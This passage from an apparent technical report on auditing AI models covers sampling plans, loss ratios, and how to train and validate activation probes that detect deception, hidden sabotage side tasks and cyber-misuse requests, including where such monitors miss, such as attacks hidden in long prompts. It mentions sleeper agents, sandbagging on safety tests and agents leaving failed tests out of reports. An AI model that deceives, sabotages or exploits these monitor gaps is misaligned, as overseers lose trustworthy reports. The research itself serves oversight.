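Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one campaign that provokes nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, on which an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%, testers need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five campaigns that provoked nothing would together be weaker evidence than the single one in the first example. These success rates are illustrative. To measure the real ones, testers need a reference model known to have the problem and models known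 to be acceptable.

### Where 5% and 10% come from

Truett recommends an alpha of 5%, or 10% at most, and a beta of no more than 10%, though nothing in the mathematics singles out these values. Truett also reports that US defence tests often accept 20% for either because of cost. At an alpha of 20%, a supplier whose system exactly meets the requirement would have a one-in-five chance of failing. Truett thinks decision-makers should hear about any alpha above 10% and the cost of reducing it.

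Whose risk alpha denotes depends on what the test presumes. In acceptance sampling it is the producer's risk, but defence testers traditionally presume that a system falls short, which makes alpha the consumer's risk. From "alpha = 5%" alone, a reader cannot tell which party is better protected.

Industrial custom gives the producer the smaller risk. That may be reasonable for lamps, which a buyer can replace, but it is harder to defend when the buyer's side includes the public. Exchanging the two figures adds only 21 sessions in this case. With an AQL of 1% and an LQ of 5%, the smallest plan with a producer's risk of at most 10% and a consumer's risk of at most 5% is (153, 3), compared with (132, 3) under the customary figures.

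### Deriving the limit from costs

An alternative to convention is to start from the costs. Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Let q be the probability, after the test, that the model is unsafe. Deploying then has an expected cost of q × L, in units of one needless delay, and holding back has an expected cost of 1 − q. Deployment is the cheaper choice when

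q / (1 − q) ≤ 1/L.

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the odds before the test, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the test result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. The auditor should therefore recommend deployment only if

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

If n examples produce no failures, the likelihood ratio is Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ, where p₁ is the unsafe model's failure rate and p₀ is the acceptable model's. Kaur considers a regulator who treats an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator can approve deployment only if Λ is at most 1/100. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% then takes 915 examples with no failures, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204.

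The rule of three requires only about 300 clean examples at a 1% failure rate because it doesn't account for how often an acceptable model would produce the same result. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 299 examples without a failure, compared with 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time. The clean run is thus only 4.5 times as likely from the better model. If the two failure rates were equally likely beforehand, there is still an 18% chance after the clean run that the model is the worse one.

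Kaur's figures measure how strong the evidence is when a model has no failures, but they would make a poor sampling plan. An acceptable model that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 1% chance of getting through 915 examples without a failure, so an auditor who allowed no failures would almost always reject it. Allowing some failures makes the model more likely to pass, but each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and it takes about 138 examples without a failure to offset that. To get evidence at least as strong as 915 examples with no failures, and still pass such a model about 94% of the time, the auditor would need roughly 7,500 examples and a limit of 47 failures.

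The answer also depends heavily on the prior odds. The next table applies the same formula to other priors, with L still at 100.

| Prior probability that the model is unsafe | Largest acceptable Λ | Clean examples to separate 1% from 0.5% | Clean examples to separate 0.1% from 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 639 | 6,433 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 330 | 3,319 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 2 | 21 |

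A developer who persuaded the auditor that only one model in a hundred is unsafe would need two clean examples. The method is sound, but it shifts much of the argument from the test to the prior, and there may be little evidence for the prior when a model is new. Fixed limits on alpha and beta avoid this problem because parties who disagree about the prior can still agree on a plan. However, they still need the prior and the loss ratio to judge whether the plan is strict enough.

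### The chance that an accepted model is bad

Beta alone does not give the chance that an accepted model is bad, which also depends on the share of bad models among those submitted. If that share is π,

P(bad | accepted) = π × beta / [π × beta + (1 − π) × (1 − alpha)].

Suppose a fifth of submitted models are at the LQ and the rest are at the AQL, with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%. Of 1,000 models, 20 of the 200 bad ones and 760 of the 800 acceptable ones pass. The probability that a passing model is bad is therefore 20/780, or about 2.6%. The right-hand column of the next table gives the largest loss ratio at which such a pass justifies deployment.

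| Share of submitted models that are bad | Probability that an accepted model is bad | Largest loss ratio a pass can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 940 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 180 |
| 20% | 2.6% | 38 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 80% | 29.6% | 2.4 |

With the customary risks and a 20% prior, a pass is enough to support deployment only if a wrongful acceptance is at most 38 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If it is 100 times as bad, the auditor needs a consumer's risk of about 3.8%. The plan (190, 4) achieves that for an AQL of 1% and an LQ of 5%, and its 190 sessions are not a large increase over 132.

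Under (132, 3) and a 20% prior that the model is bad, a model that passes with no failures has a 0.1% chance of being bad, but one that passes with exactly three has a 13% chance. If the auditor reports only "accepted", the deployment committee cannot tell these cases apart.

### Why a traffic filter needs different weights

Developers already put numbers on the two kinds of error when they set thresholds for probes that filter traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates, with these weights:

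- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic;
- 5 for missed attacks;
- 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach happened.

Their reason is that attacks are very rare. (They wrote "true negatives are very rare", but evidently meant attacks.) They wanted the probes almost never to flag ordinary requests, but accepted occasional false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data they used to set thresholds contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the final scores. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many.

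Under the loss-ratio formula, a filter's designers can give false alarms more weight than misses even if they consider each missed attack far worse, because attacks are rare. If O is the odds that a request is an attack and L is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the FPR should have 1/(L × O) times the weight of the miss rate. Weights of 50 on the FPR and 5 on the miss rate make that ratio 10. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an invented figure), those weights would imply that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

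In a deployment audit, O is the odds that the model itself is unsafe, and few people would put those at one in 10,000. With a 20% prior and a loss ratio of 100, the formula gives the consumer's risk 25 times the weight of the producer's risk. A false alarm in a filter may block a paying user, and even a low rate adds up over millions of requests, but in an audit of 300 transcripts, a false alarm may only mean that someone has to read one of them. An auditor who borrows a filter's probe should therefore consider lowering its threshold and reading more flagged transcripts, because a threshold that suits the filter will miss failures that the auditor would have time to catch.

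### Who should set the limits

Developers, auditors and regulators each have a claim to set the failure rates and the risks. The developer knows most about the consequences of delay and often pays for the testing, but it gains from a lenient plan because others bear much of the harm if a bad model passes. An auditor understands what the tests can detect, but may depend on the developer for access or income. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. They also note that auditors are themselves audited, and that some industries have agencies that oversee auditors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States.

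A regulator is the natural representative of people who have no contract with the developer. But a regulator may be too cautious, because the public notices the harm from a bad model more readily than the benefits it loses when a good one is late. It may also know less than the developer about how the model fails. Kaur proposes recording the harm categories, detectable failure rates and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment, and having independent evaluators judge whether the test is adequate for the claim it supports. Kaur's reporting template includes the loss ratio and the prior odds, so outsiders could at least see what the developer had assumed.

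The mathematics allows a regulator to set the LQ and the consumer's risk, and let the developer choose any plan that meets them. If the regulator set an LQ of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, for example, the developer could decide how much testing to pay for.

| Plan | Chance of rejecting a model that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| (45, 0) | 36% |
| (77, 1) | 18% |
| (105, 2) | 9% |
| (132, 3) | 4% |

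Every plan gives the public about the same protection against a model at the LQ, and a developer that wants a lower risk of rejection has to use more examples. This seems fairer than letting one party set everything, as long as the developer chooses the plan before seeing any results. It doesn't resolve the argument over whether 5% and 10% are the right limits.

### What current evaluator arrangements settle

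The agreements that AI companies announced with outside evaluators in late 2026 mainly concern access and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's six evaluators, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

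That power greatly affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Similar redactions in a probe audit could leave readers with a verdict but without the sample size, failure count or thresholds needed to calculate the two risks.

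OpenAI's agreements give each assessor a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements that set out these terms. Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which is perhaps the closest of these projects to checking a sampling plan. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

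Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

Better access would help an auditor draw representative examples and check a probe's errors. But rights to inspect and publish do not determine what failure rate should block a deployment or how much risk of a wrong verdict is tolerable. Anthropic presents outside evaluation as a way to be accountable for its own decisions, which leaves the final choice with the company.

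Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A company that uses a model this way has already accepted it for one use before the release audit begins, so it needs a failure limit and a consumer's risk for that earlier decision as well.

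## How many examples it takes to train a probe and measure its error rates

The sampling plans above assume an inspector who never makes mistakes, but probes do. To allow for these mistakes, an auditor has to know how often they happen, which takes labelled examples beyond those used to train the probe. About a hundred examples can be enough for training, but measuring the error rates often takes several hundred and sometimes thousands.

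### Learning curves

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how probes improve as their training sets grow. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. There were separate probes for three concepts:

- high-stakes, meaning that the situation in the conversation is a serious one;
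- harmful, meaning that following the assistant's reply could hurt someone;
- instruction, meaning that the reply does what the user asked.

Each concept had four to six test sets, 14 in all, containing different kinds of conversation. The high-stakes sets, for example, ranged from medical transcripts to records of an assistant using software tools. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 examples, with eight random draws at each size, and scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A curve counted as level once no further doubling of the data raised AUROC by more than 0.01.

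| Concept | Training examples at which the curve levelled off | AUROC lost by using 80 examples instead of 590 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 110 to 170 | 0.007 to 0.024 |
| Harmful | 110 to 350 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
| Instruction | 350 to more than 590 | 0.076 to 0.208 |

The ranges cover results for training data written by four language models. Two of the four instruction curves were still rising at 590. The levelling-off points are rough because random variation could move any of them to the next size tested. But the order of the concepts also held for three smaller models and for real conversations.

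These results apply when the model writing the examples has a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. When it had only a definition of the concept and one example, instruction probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples, compared with 0.84 when it had the description. An auditor with the wrong kind of examples may therefore gain little by collecting more of them.

The table also leaves out the development data. Checkervarty stopped each training run when the probe no longer improved on a separate development set. Those sets contained 1,908, 290 and 404 labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests. An auditor with only 110 examples might get a worse probe.

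### Why some concepts need more examples

Instruction had six test sets and the other concepts had four, so its probes might have needed more data because they had more to learn. Checkervarty tested this by training probes on one kind of conversation at a time and measuring the half-gain size, the number of examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. This was about 7 examples for both high-stakes and harmful and 11 for instruction, so no concept was much harder than the others.

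How well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others depended on the concept. The AUROC on the other kinds was 0.98 for high-stakes probes, 0.86 for harmful and 0.80 for instruction. The low instruction score is understandable because the instruction tests covered very different behaviours. In one, the assistant refuses a harmless request. In another, it keeps answering from an old document after the user has supplied a new one, so a probe that has learned to recognise refusals has little to go on. Checkervarty estimates that poor transfer explains 79% of the extra data that instruction probes needed, measured on a logarithmic scale, or 66% with real conversations.

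The paper offers a rough formula for planning. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, the half-gain size for the whole mixture is that of a single kind multiplied by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

R is 1 with perfect transfer (T = 1), so extra kinds require no additional examples, and K with no transfer (T = 0.5), so the auditor needs a separate set of examples for each kind. If an auditor lists five ways a coding agent might mislead its users and measures T at 0.75, R is 3. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and on 8 of 13 with generated ones, so it is accurate enough for a budget but not for a precise forecast.

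The three concepts do not include deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently, and *AgentDecept* trained separate probes for false claims, omissions and evasive wording. Deception may therefore behave more like the instruction concept than the high-stakes concept. If so, an auditor would probably need several hundred training examples, spread across every form of deception that matters for the audit.

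### From three positives to a million

An auditor of a mostly honest model may have thousands of honest answers (negatives) and only a handful of dishonest ones (positives). Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained with few positives on spam emails and on dishonest answers from a language model. They trained each probe on one to ten positives and either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

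For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks, and raised sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by nine percentage points for spam and three for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. Having a language model write more spam examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but the probes got worse when the generated examples outnumbered the real ones by ten or twenty to one. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so the results may not carry over to subtle misbehaviour.

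Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on subsets of their collection of falsehoods, from about 3,000 transcripts up to the full 152,980, and tested whether the probes could detect when an agent was working on a hidden task. On the three largest models they studied, performance was still improving at the full size. Every subset drew equally on all 28 sources in the collection, so the gains came from more examples per source rather than from new sources.

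This is consistent with the finding that some probes level off at 110 examples. Checkervarty's best results came from training data written to resemble the tests. About three-quarters of the falsehood collection, however, is existing material with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the tests involved agents carrying out long tasks with software tools, so the probes had to generalise much further. Some were also far larger, with about seven million parameters compared with about 25,000 in the simplest ones.

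Developers of commercial safeguards use even more examples. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled segments of agents' work. Few auditors could assemble that many, but they may not have to, because they can use a probe that someone else has trained. They would still need to measure how well it works on the model they are auditing.

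### Measuring the two error rates

An auditor cannot use the training examples to measure how accurate a probe is. A linear probe that reads several thousand activation values can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The auditor therefore needs a validation set of examples that were not used to build the probe.

An auditor can estimate sensitivity only from the positive examples in that set, and the FPR only from the negative ones.

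The binomial calculation from the sampling plans applies separately to positive and negative examples. At 95% confidence, an auditor needs 29 positives without a miss to show that sensitivity is above 90%, and 299 negatives without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 1%. If the probe makes mistakes, the auditor needs more examples.

| Errors observed | Positives needed to show sensitivity above 90% | Negatives needed to show FPR below 1% | Negatives needed to show FPR below 0.1% |
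|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 | 7,752 |

The test in the top row needs the fewest negatives but is the most likely to reject a good probe. A probe with a true FPR of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 negatives, but a 93% chance of producing at most three on 773.

Many probes have nowhere near 90% sensitivity at a strict threshold. For these the auditor needs an estimate, and the usual formula for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is

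n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²,

where s is the expected sensitivity. If s is about 60% and the auditor wants to know it to within five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 positives. A margin of ten points takes only 93.

Positive examples are usually harder to collect than negative ones. If a model deceives users in 1% of sessions, an auditor would have to label about 2,900 ordinary sessions to find 29 deceptive ones. Researchers therefore produce deceptive examples deliberately, by instructing a model to pursue a hidden task or putting it under pressure to lie, though these examples may not show real deception.

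The same scarcity limits how precisely an auditor can measure the sensitivity of a probe trained on a few positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not hold back any positives for tuning their probes because someone with only a handful could not spare them. They could still measure how well the probes worked because they had a separate labelled test set. Suppose an auditor has only six confirmed cases of deception, trains a probe on three and finds that it catches the other three. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probe's sensitivity is above 37%. Catching ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to only 74%.

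### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC combines a probe's performance at every threshold, but an auditor uses only one, and often a strict one. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (FPR), and AUROC is the area under it. FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that caught nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at higher FPRs would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

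It is possible to work out what a given AUROC guarantees. Suppose a probe has sensitivity s at an FPR of f. The curve never falls as the FPR rises, so it is no higher than s anywhere to the left of f. The area above the curve is then at least f(1 − s), which gives

s ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f.

An AUROC of 0.98 guarantees a sensitivity of at least 60% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, but at an FPR of 2% or less, sensitivity could be zero. Guaranteeing even 50% sensitivity at an FPR of 1% requires an AUROC of at least 0.995.

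Real detectors with almost the same AUROC can differ greatly at a strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a probe with a monitor that used the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 to read transcripts of an agent's actions. In BashArena, a test environment for agents with extensive control over a computer system, the probe had an AUROC of 0.980 and the monitor 0.976 on the same steps. At an FPR of 1%, the probe flagged 73% of the steps taken after the agent had begun its hidden task, and the monitor flagged 35%.

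The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has a similarly high AUROC of 0.979. *AgentDecept* replayed agents' sessions through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used that model's activations to detect false claims about what an agent had done. The test set had 37 sessions containing such claims and 295 without them, all produced by Google's Gemini models.

| Threshold set for an FPR of | Deceptive sessions caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval for sensitivity |
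|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 39% to 73% |
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 8% to 35% |

The intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method. With so few positives, the sensitivity at the 2% setting could plausibly be from two-fifths to nearly three-quarters, which is too wide for planning an audit. The results are even less informative about other forms of deception. Adding the probes for omissions and evasive wording brought the number of positives to only 39, and the combined detector detected 14 of them at the 2% setting. It probably did worse because any of the three probes can raise an alarm, so they need stricter thresholds to keep the overall FPR the same.

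### Errors per turn and errors per session

The false positive rates in that table apply to single turns, but the sensitivities apply to whole sessions. Sessions in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest sessions of that length would have at least one. That share would rise to 28% at 2% per turn and 56% at 5%. False alarms probably cluster in certain sessions, which would make the true figures lower. Even so, an auditor who read "2% FPR" as two false alarms per hundred sessions could greatly underestimate how many honest sessions the probe would flag.

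Alfano and colleagues instead set their probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation traces, each a whole session, and then counted how many harmful segments it caught in the test data. The probe caught 93.1%, compared with 72.7% for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. This way of reporting results is more demanding because a long harmless session has many chances to trigger a false alarm, while a harmful segment counts as caught only if the probe flags that segment.

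An audit that passes or fails whole sessions needs both rates measured per session. The simplest way to measure them is to run the probe on complete sessions, some honest and some deceptive, and count each session once, no matter how many turns the probe flags. The 299 negatives in the earlier table are then 299 honest sessions.

### Published error rates for deception probes

Early results for deception probes were very good. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another contained simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96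 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

Ordinary chat is an easy set of negatives. The probe may well give an honest answer about insider trading a higher deception score than it gives a recipe. If so, an auditor who drew negatives from scenarios that tempt the model to lie would see a false alarm rate above 1% at that threshold.

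Hollinsworth and colleagues used harder negatives. In each of 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks for testing sabotage by agents, they ran each model 25 times with only an innocent task and 25 times with a hidden side task added, for 700 episodes per model. A language model judged which steps served the side task, and every step from the first of these onwards counted as a positive. Earlier steps and all steps in the innocent episodes counted as negatives, so the probe had to distinguish sabotage from honest work on the same assignment.

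The researchers scored each step by appending the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and comparing the probe's scores when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The table gives the sensitivity of one of their better designs, which summarises activations from six layers and many tokens.

| Model under test | Negative steps | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | At 2% FPR | At 5% FPR |
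|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16,896 | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 13,397 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 25,120 | 29.1% | 41.5% | 72.1% |

Probes with the same design and training transcripts were two and a half times as sensitive on one model as on another at a 1% false positive rate. The best design also varied by model. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, a simple linear probe had a sensitivity of 45.6% at that rate, well above that of the more elaborate probe. An auditor therefore cannot take a probe's sensitivity from a paper about a different model, even when the design and training transcripts are the same.

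These sets are large, but they contain less information than the same number of independent steps would, because steps from one episode tend to resemble one another. The positives for Kimi K3, for example, were 2,233 steps from 307 episodes. Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole episodes when they calculated their margins of error.

### How the Gemini probes failed on long prompts

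A validation set can be misleading when it omits an important kind of input, as happened with the probes Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts (1,969 attacks and 1,206 ordinary requests), none of them very long. The tests included more than 33,000 ordinary prompts, about 900 short attacks, and attacks hidden in code in prompts of close to a million tokens.

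| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe averages its scores over tokens, so a short malicious request has almost no effect on the score of a very long prompt. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others but has a similar problem. The selected probe avoids this by taking the highest score from any window of ten tokens. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

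An auditor who had validated the linear probe only on short attacks would have estimated that it missed about one in seven. Testing more short attacks would have made that estimate more precise without revealing that the probe missed nearly every long attack. The false positive rate can change just as sharply with prompt length. Another design caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones.

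Overlap with the training data can greatly reduce the size of a usable validation set. Kramár and colleagues began with 2,147 long attacks, but 1,711 of them were built from requests that also appeared in the training data. Removing these left 436. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231, so the final test probably used 231 attacks. If so, the selected probe missed seven, and the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 6%.

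### Setting the threshold before measuring

Machine-learning papers usually choose a threshold on a validation set and measure performance on a test set. In an audit, "validation set" means the examples used to measure error rates, so examples that help to choose the threshold belong with the training data. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on one collection of prompts and measured errors on another with no prompts in common.

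This separation is needed because the sample sizes above assume that the probe and its threshold are fixed, so errors on new examples are a matter of chance. An auditor who adjusts the threshold after seeing the scores partly chooses the number of errors.

If an auditor sets the threshold so that the probe flags exactly three of 300 honest sessions, the observed FPR is 1% by construction. The true FPR at that threshold has a 42% chance of being above 1% and a 6% chance of being above 2%, so the auditor still needs new honest sessions to estimate it.

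Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds this way, using negative steps from the same scenarios in which they measured sensitivity. With more than 13,000 steps for each model, chance probably had little effect on the results. But they chose the 1% FPR in their tables when they set the thresholds, and the same thresholds could produce a different FPR in new scenarios. Their sensitivities show how well the probes detect positive steps once someone has tuned the threshold to the scenarios in use.

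Choosing the best of several options distorts the estimate more, and always in the probe's favour. If an auditor tests 20 versions of a probe, differing in layer or threshold, on 37 positives, and each has a true sensitivity of 60% and makes independent errors, the best will appear to catch about 75%. Versions of one probe tend to make the same mistakes, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

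Kramár and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the data for choosing thresholds. For one design, that version had a weighted error of 4.5% on the test data. If they had used the test data to pick the version, they could have reported 2.2%.

An auditor can guard against this by recording the probe version, the threshold, the unit and the labelling rule before anyone runs the probe on the validation set. If the results are disappointing, the auditor can change the threshold, but then needs new validation examples to measure the error rates.

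An auditor who can inspect only 300 transcripts cannot measure everything from scratch. Choosing a threshold might take 300 honest sessions. Showing that the FPR is below 1% would take at least 299 more, and estimating a sensitivity near 60% to within five points would take 369 deceptive ones. That comes to 968 labelled sessions before the auditor inspects any from the model's intended use. Unless the developer or a previous auditor has already measured the probe on this model and this kind of work, the auditor will have to accept much wider margins on the probe's error rates.

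## Whether the labelled examples show real deception

All the sample sizes so far are valid only if the validation examples are labelled correctly. If some labels are wrong, the measured error rates are off by an amount that doesn't shrink as the validation set grows.

Suppose a probe is perfect, but 10% of the examples labelled deceptive are in fact honest. The probe correctly leaves those unflagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 90% when it is really 100%. If it flags 90 of 100 examples labelled deceptive, the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 95%. If it flags 9,000 of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 89.4% and 90.6%, but it still excludes the true sensitivity because the larger set has the same rate of labelling errors.

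More generally, if a share m of the positives is really honest, a probe with true sensitivity s that flags a share f of those honest examples has a measured sensitivity of

(1 − m)s + mf.

Wrong labels can make a probe look better than it is. If 40% of the examples labelled deceptive are play-acting that the probe always flags, and it flags only half of the real deception, its measured sensitivity is 70% rather than 50%. Wrong labels can also inflate the false positive rate. If 1% of the examples labelled "honest" are really deceptive, a perfect probe has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 "honest" examples without an apparent false alarm.

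Real error rates may be higher than these. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers from language models. There, an answer counts as a lie if the model gets a question right in neutral settings but wrong when the prompt makes the question look dangerous. An automated checker disputed 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones, mostly because the benchmark's answer key seemed unreliable. A wrong key doesn't settle whether a model lied, since that depends on what the model believed. But if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 66% and a false positive rate of 13%.

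### Why deception is hard to label

Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field doesn't have enough of them. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Labelling such examples is harder than correcting an answer key because the label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which are rarely clear from a transcript.

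Some apparent deception may be a conditioned response rather than an attempt to influence what someone believes. An opossum, for example, plays dead without considering what the predator thinks. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably doing something similar. The same may be true of Anthropic's sleeper agents, which responded to the year in the prompt. To tell deception from a conditioned response, researchers have to vary what the audience seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes.

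Another possibility is that the model is role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident when the President arrives to ask whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro promised that they were. MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might.

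Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the questions may have made the model suspicious. But if the model was writing fiction, a probe that didn't flag deception was correct, and the benchmark would count that as a miss.

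A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to talk out of that identity. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the identity when asked to stop role-playing. Telling Gemini it was Qwen may have given it a sincere but false belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen.

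### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, and think that all are useful but that none solves the problem.

An auditor could label knowing falsehoods instead of intentions, so ordinary errors wouldn't count. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also expect a good falsehood detector to catch every strategic deceiver, but this seems too optimistic because a coding agent can deceive with true statements, for example by leaving a failed test out of its report. It is also still unclear whether a line spoken in character is a falsehood, and the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

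Auditors can label examples using the reasoning that some models write before they answer. If that reasoning states an intention to mislead, the label is hard to dispute. But auditors who use no other source will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention. A probe that only responded to talk of deception would then get an excellent score, even though auditors most need a probe for cases where the model writes nothing incriminating.

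Researchers can train a model to deceive, which gives them plenty of lies about a subject they have chosen. However, training directly changes what the model does, and researchers still have to show that it changed what the model believes. If they also train the model to hide that belief, they can't check by asking it.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether their models also acted on the belief in new situations. For example, some of their 13 models treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. Such a model may use feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. The models based on the newer of two Qwen versions behaved as intended in 78% of these new situations. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat its user as female, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

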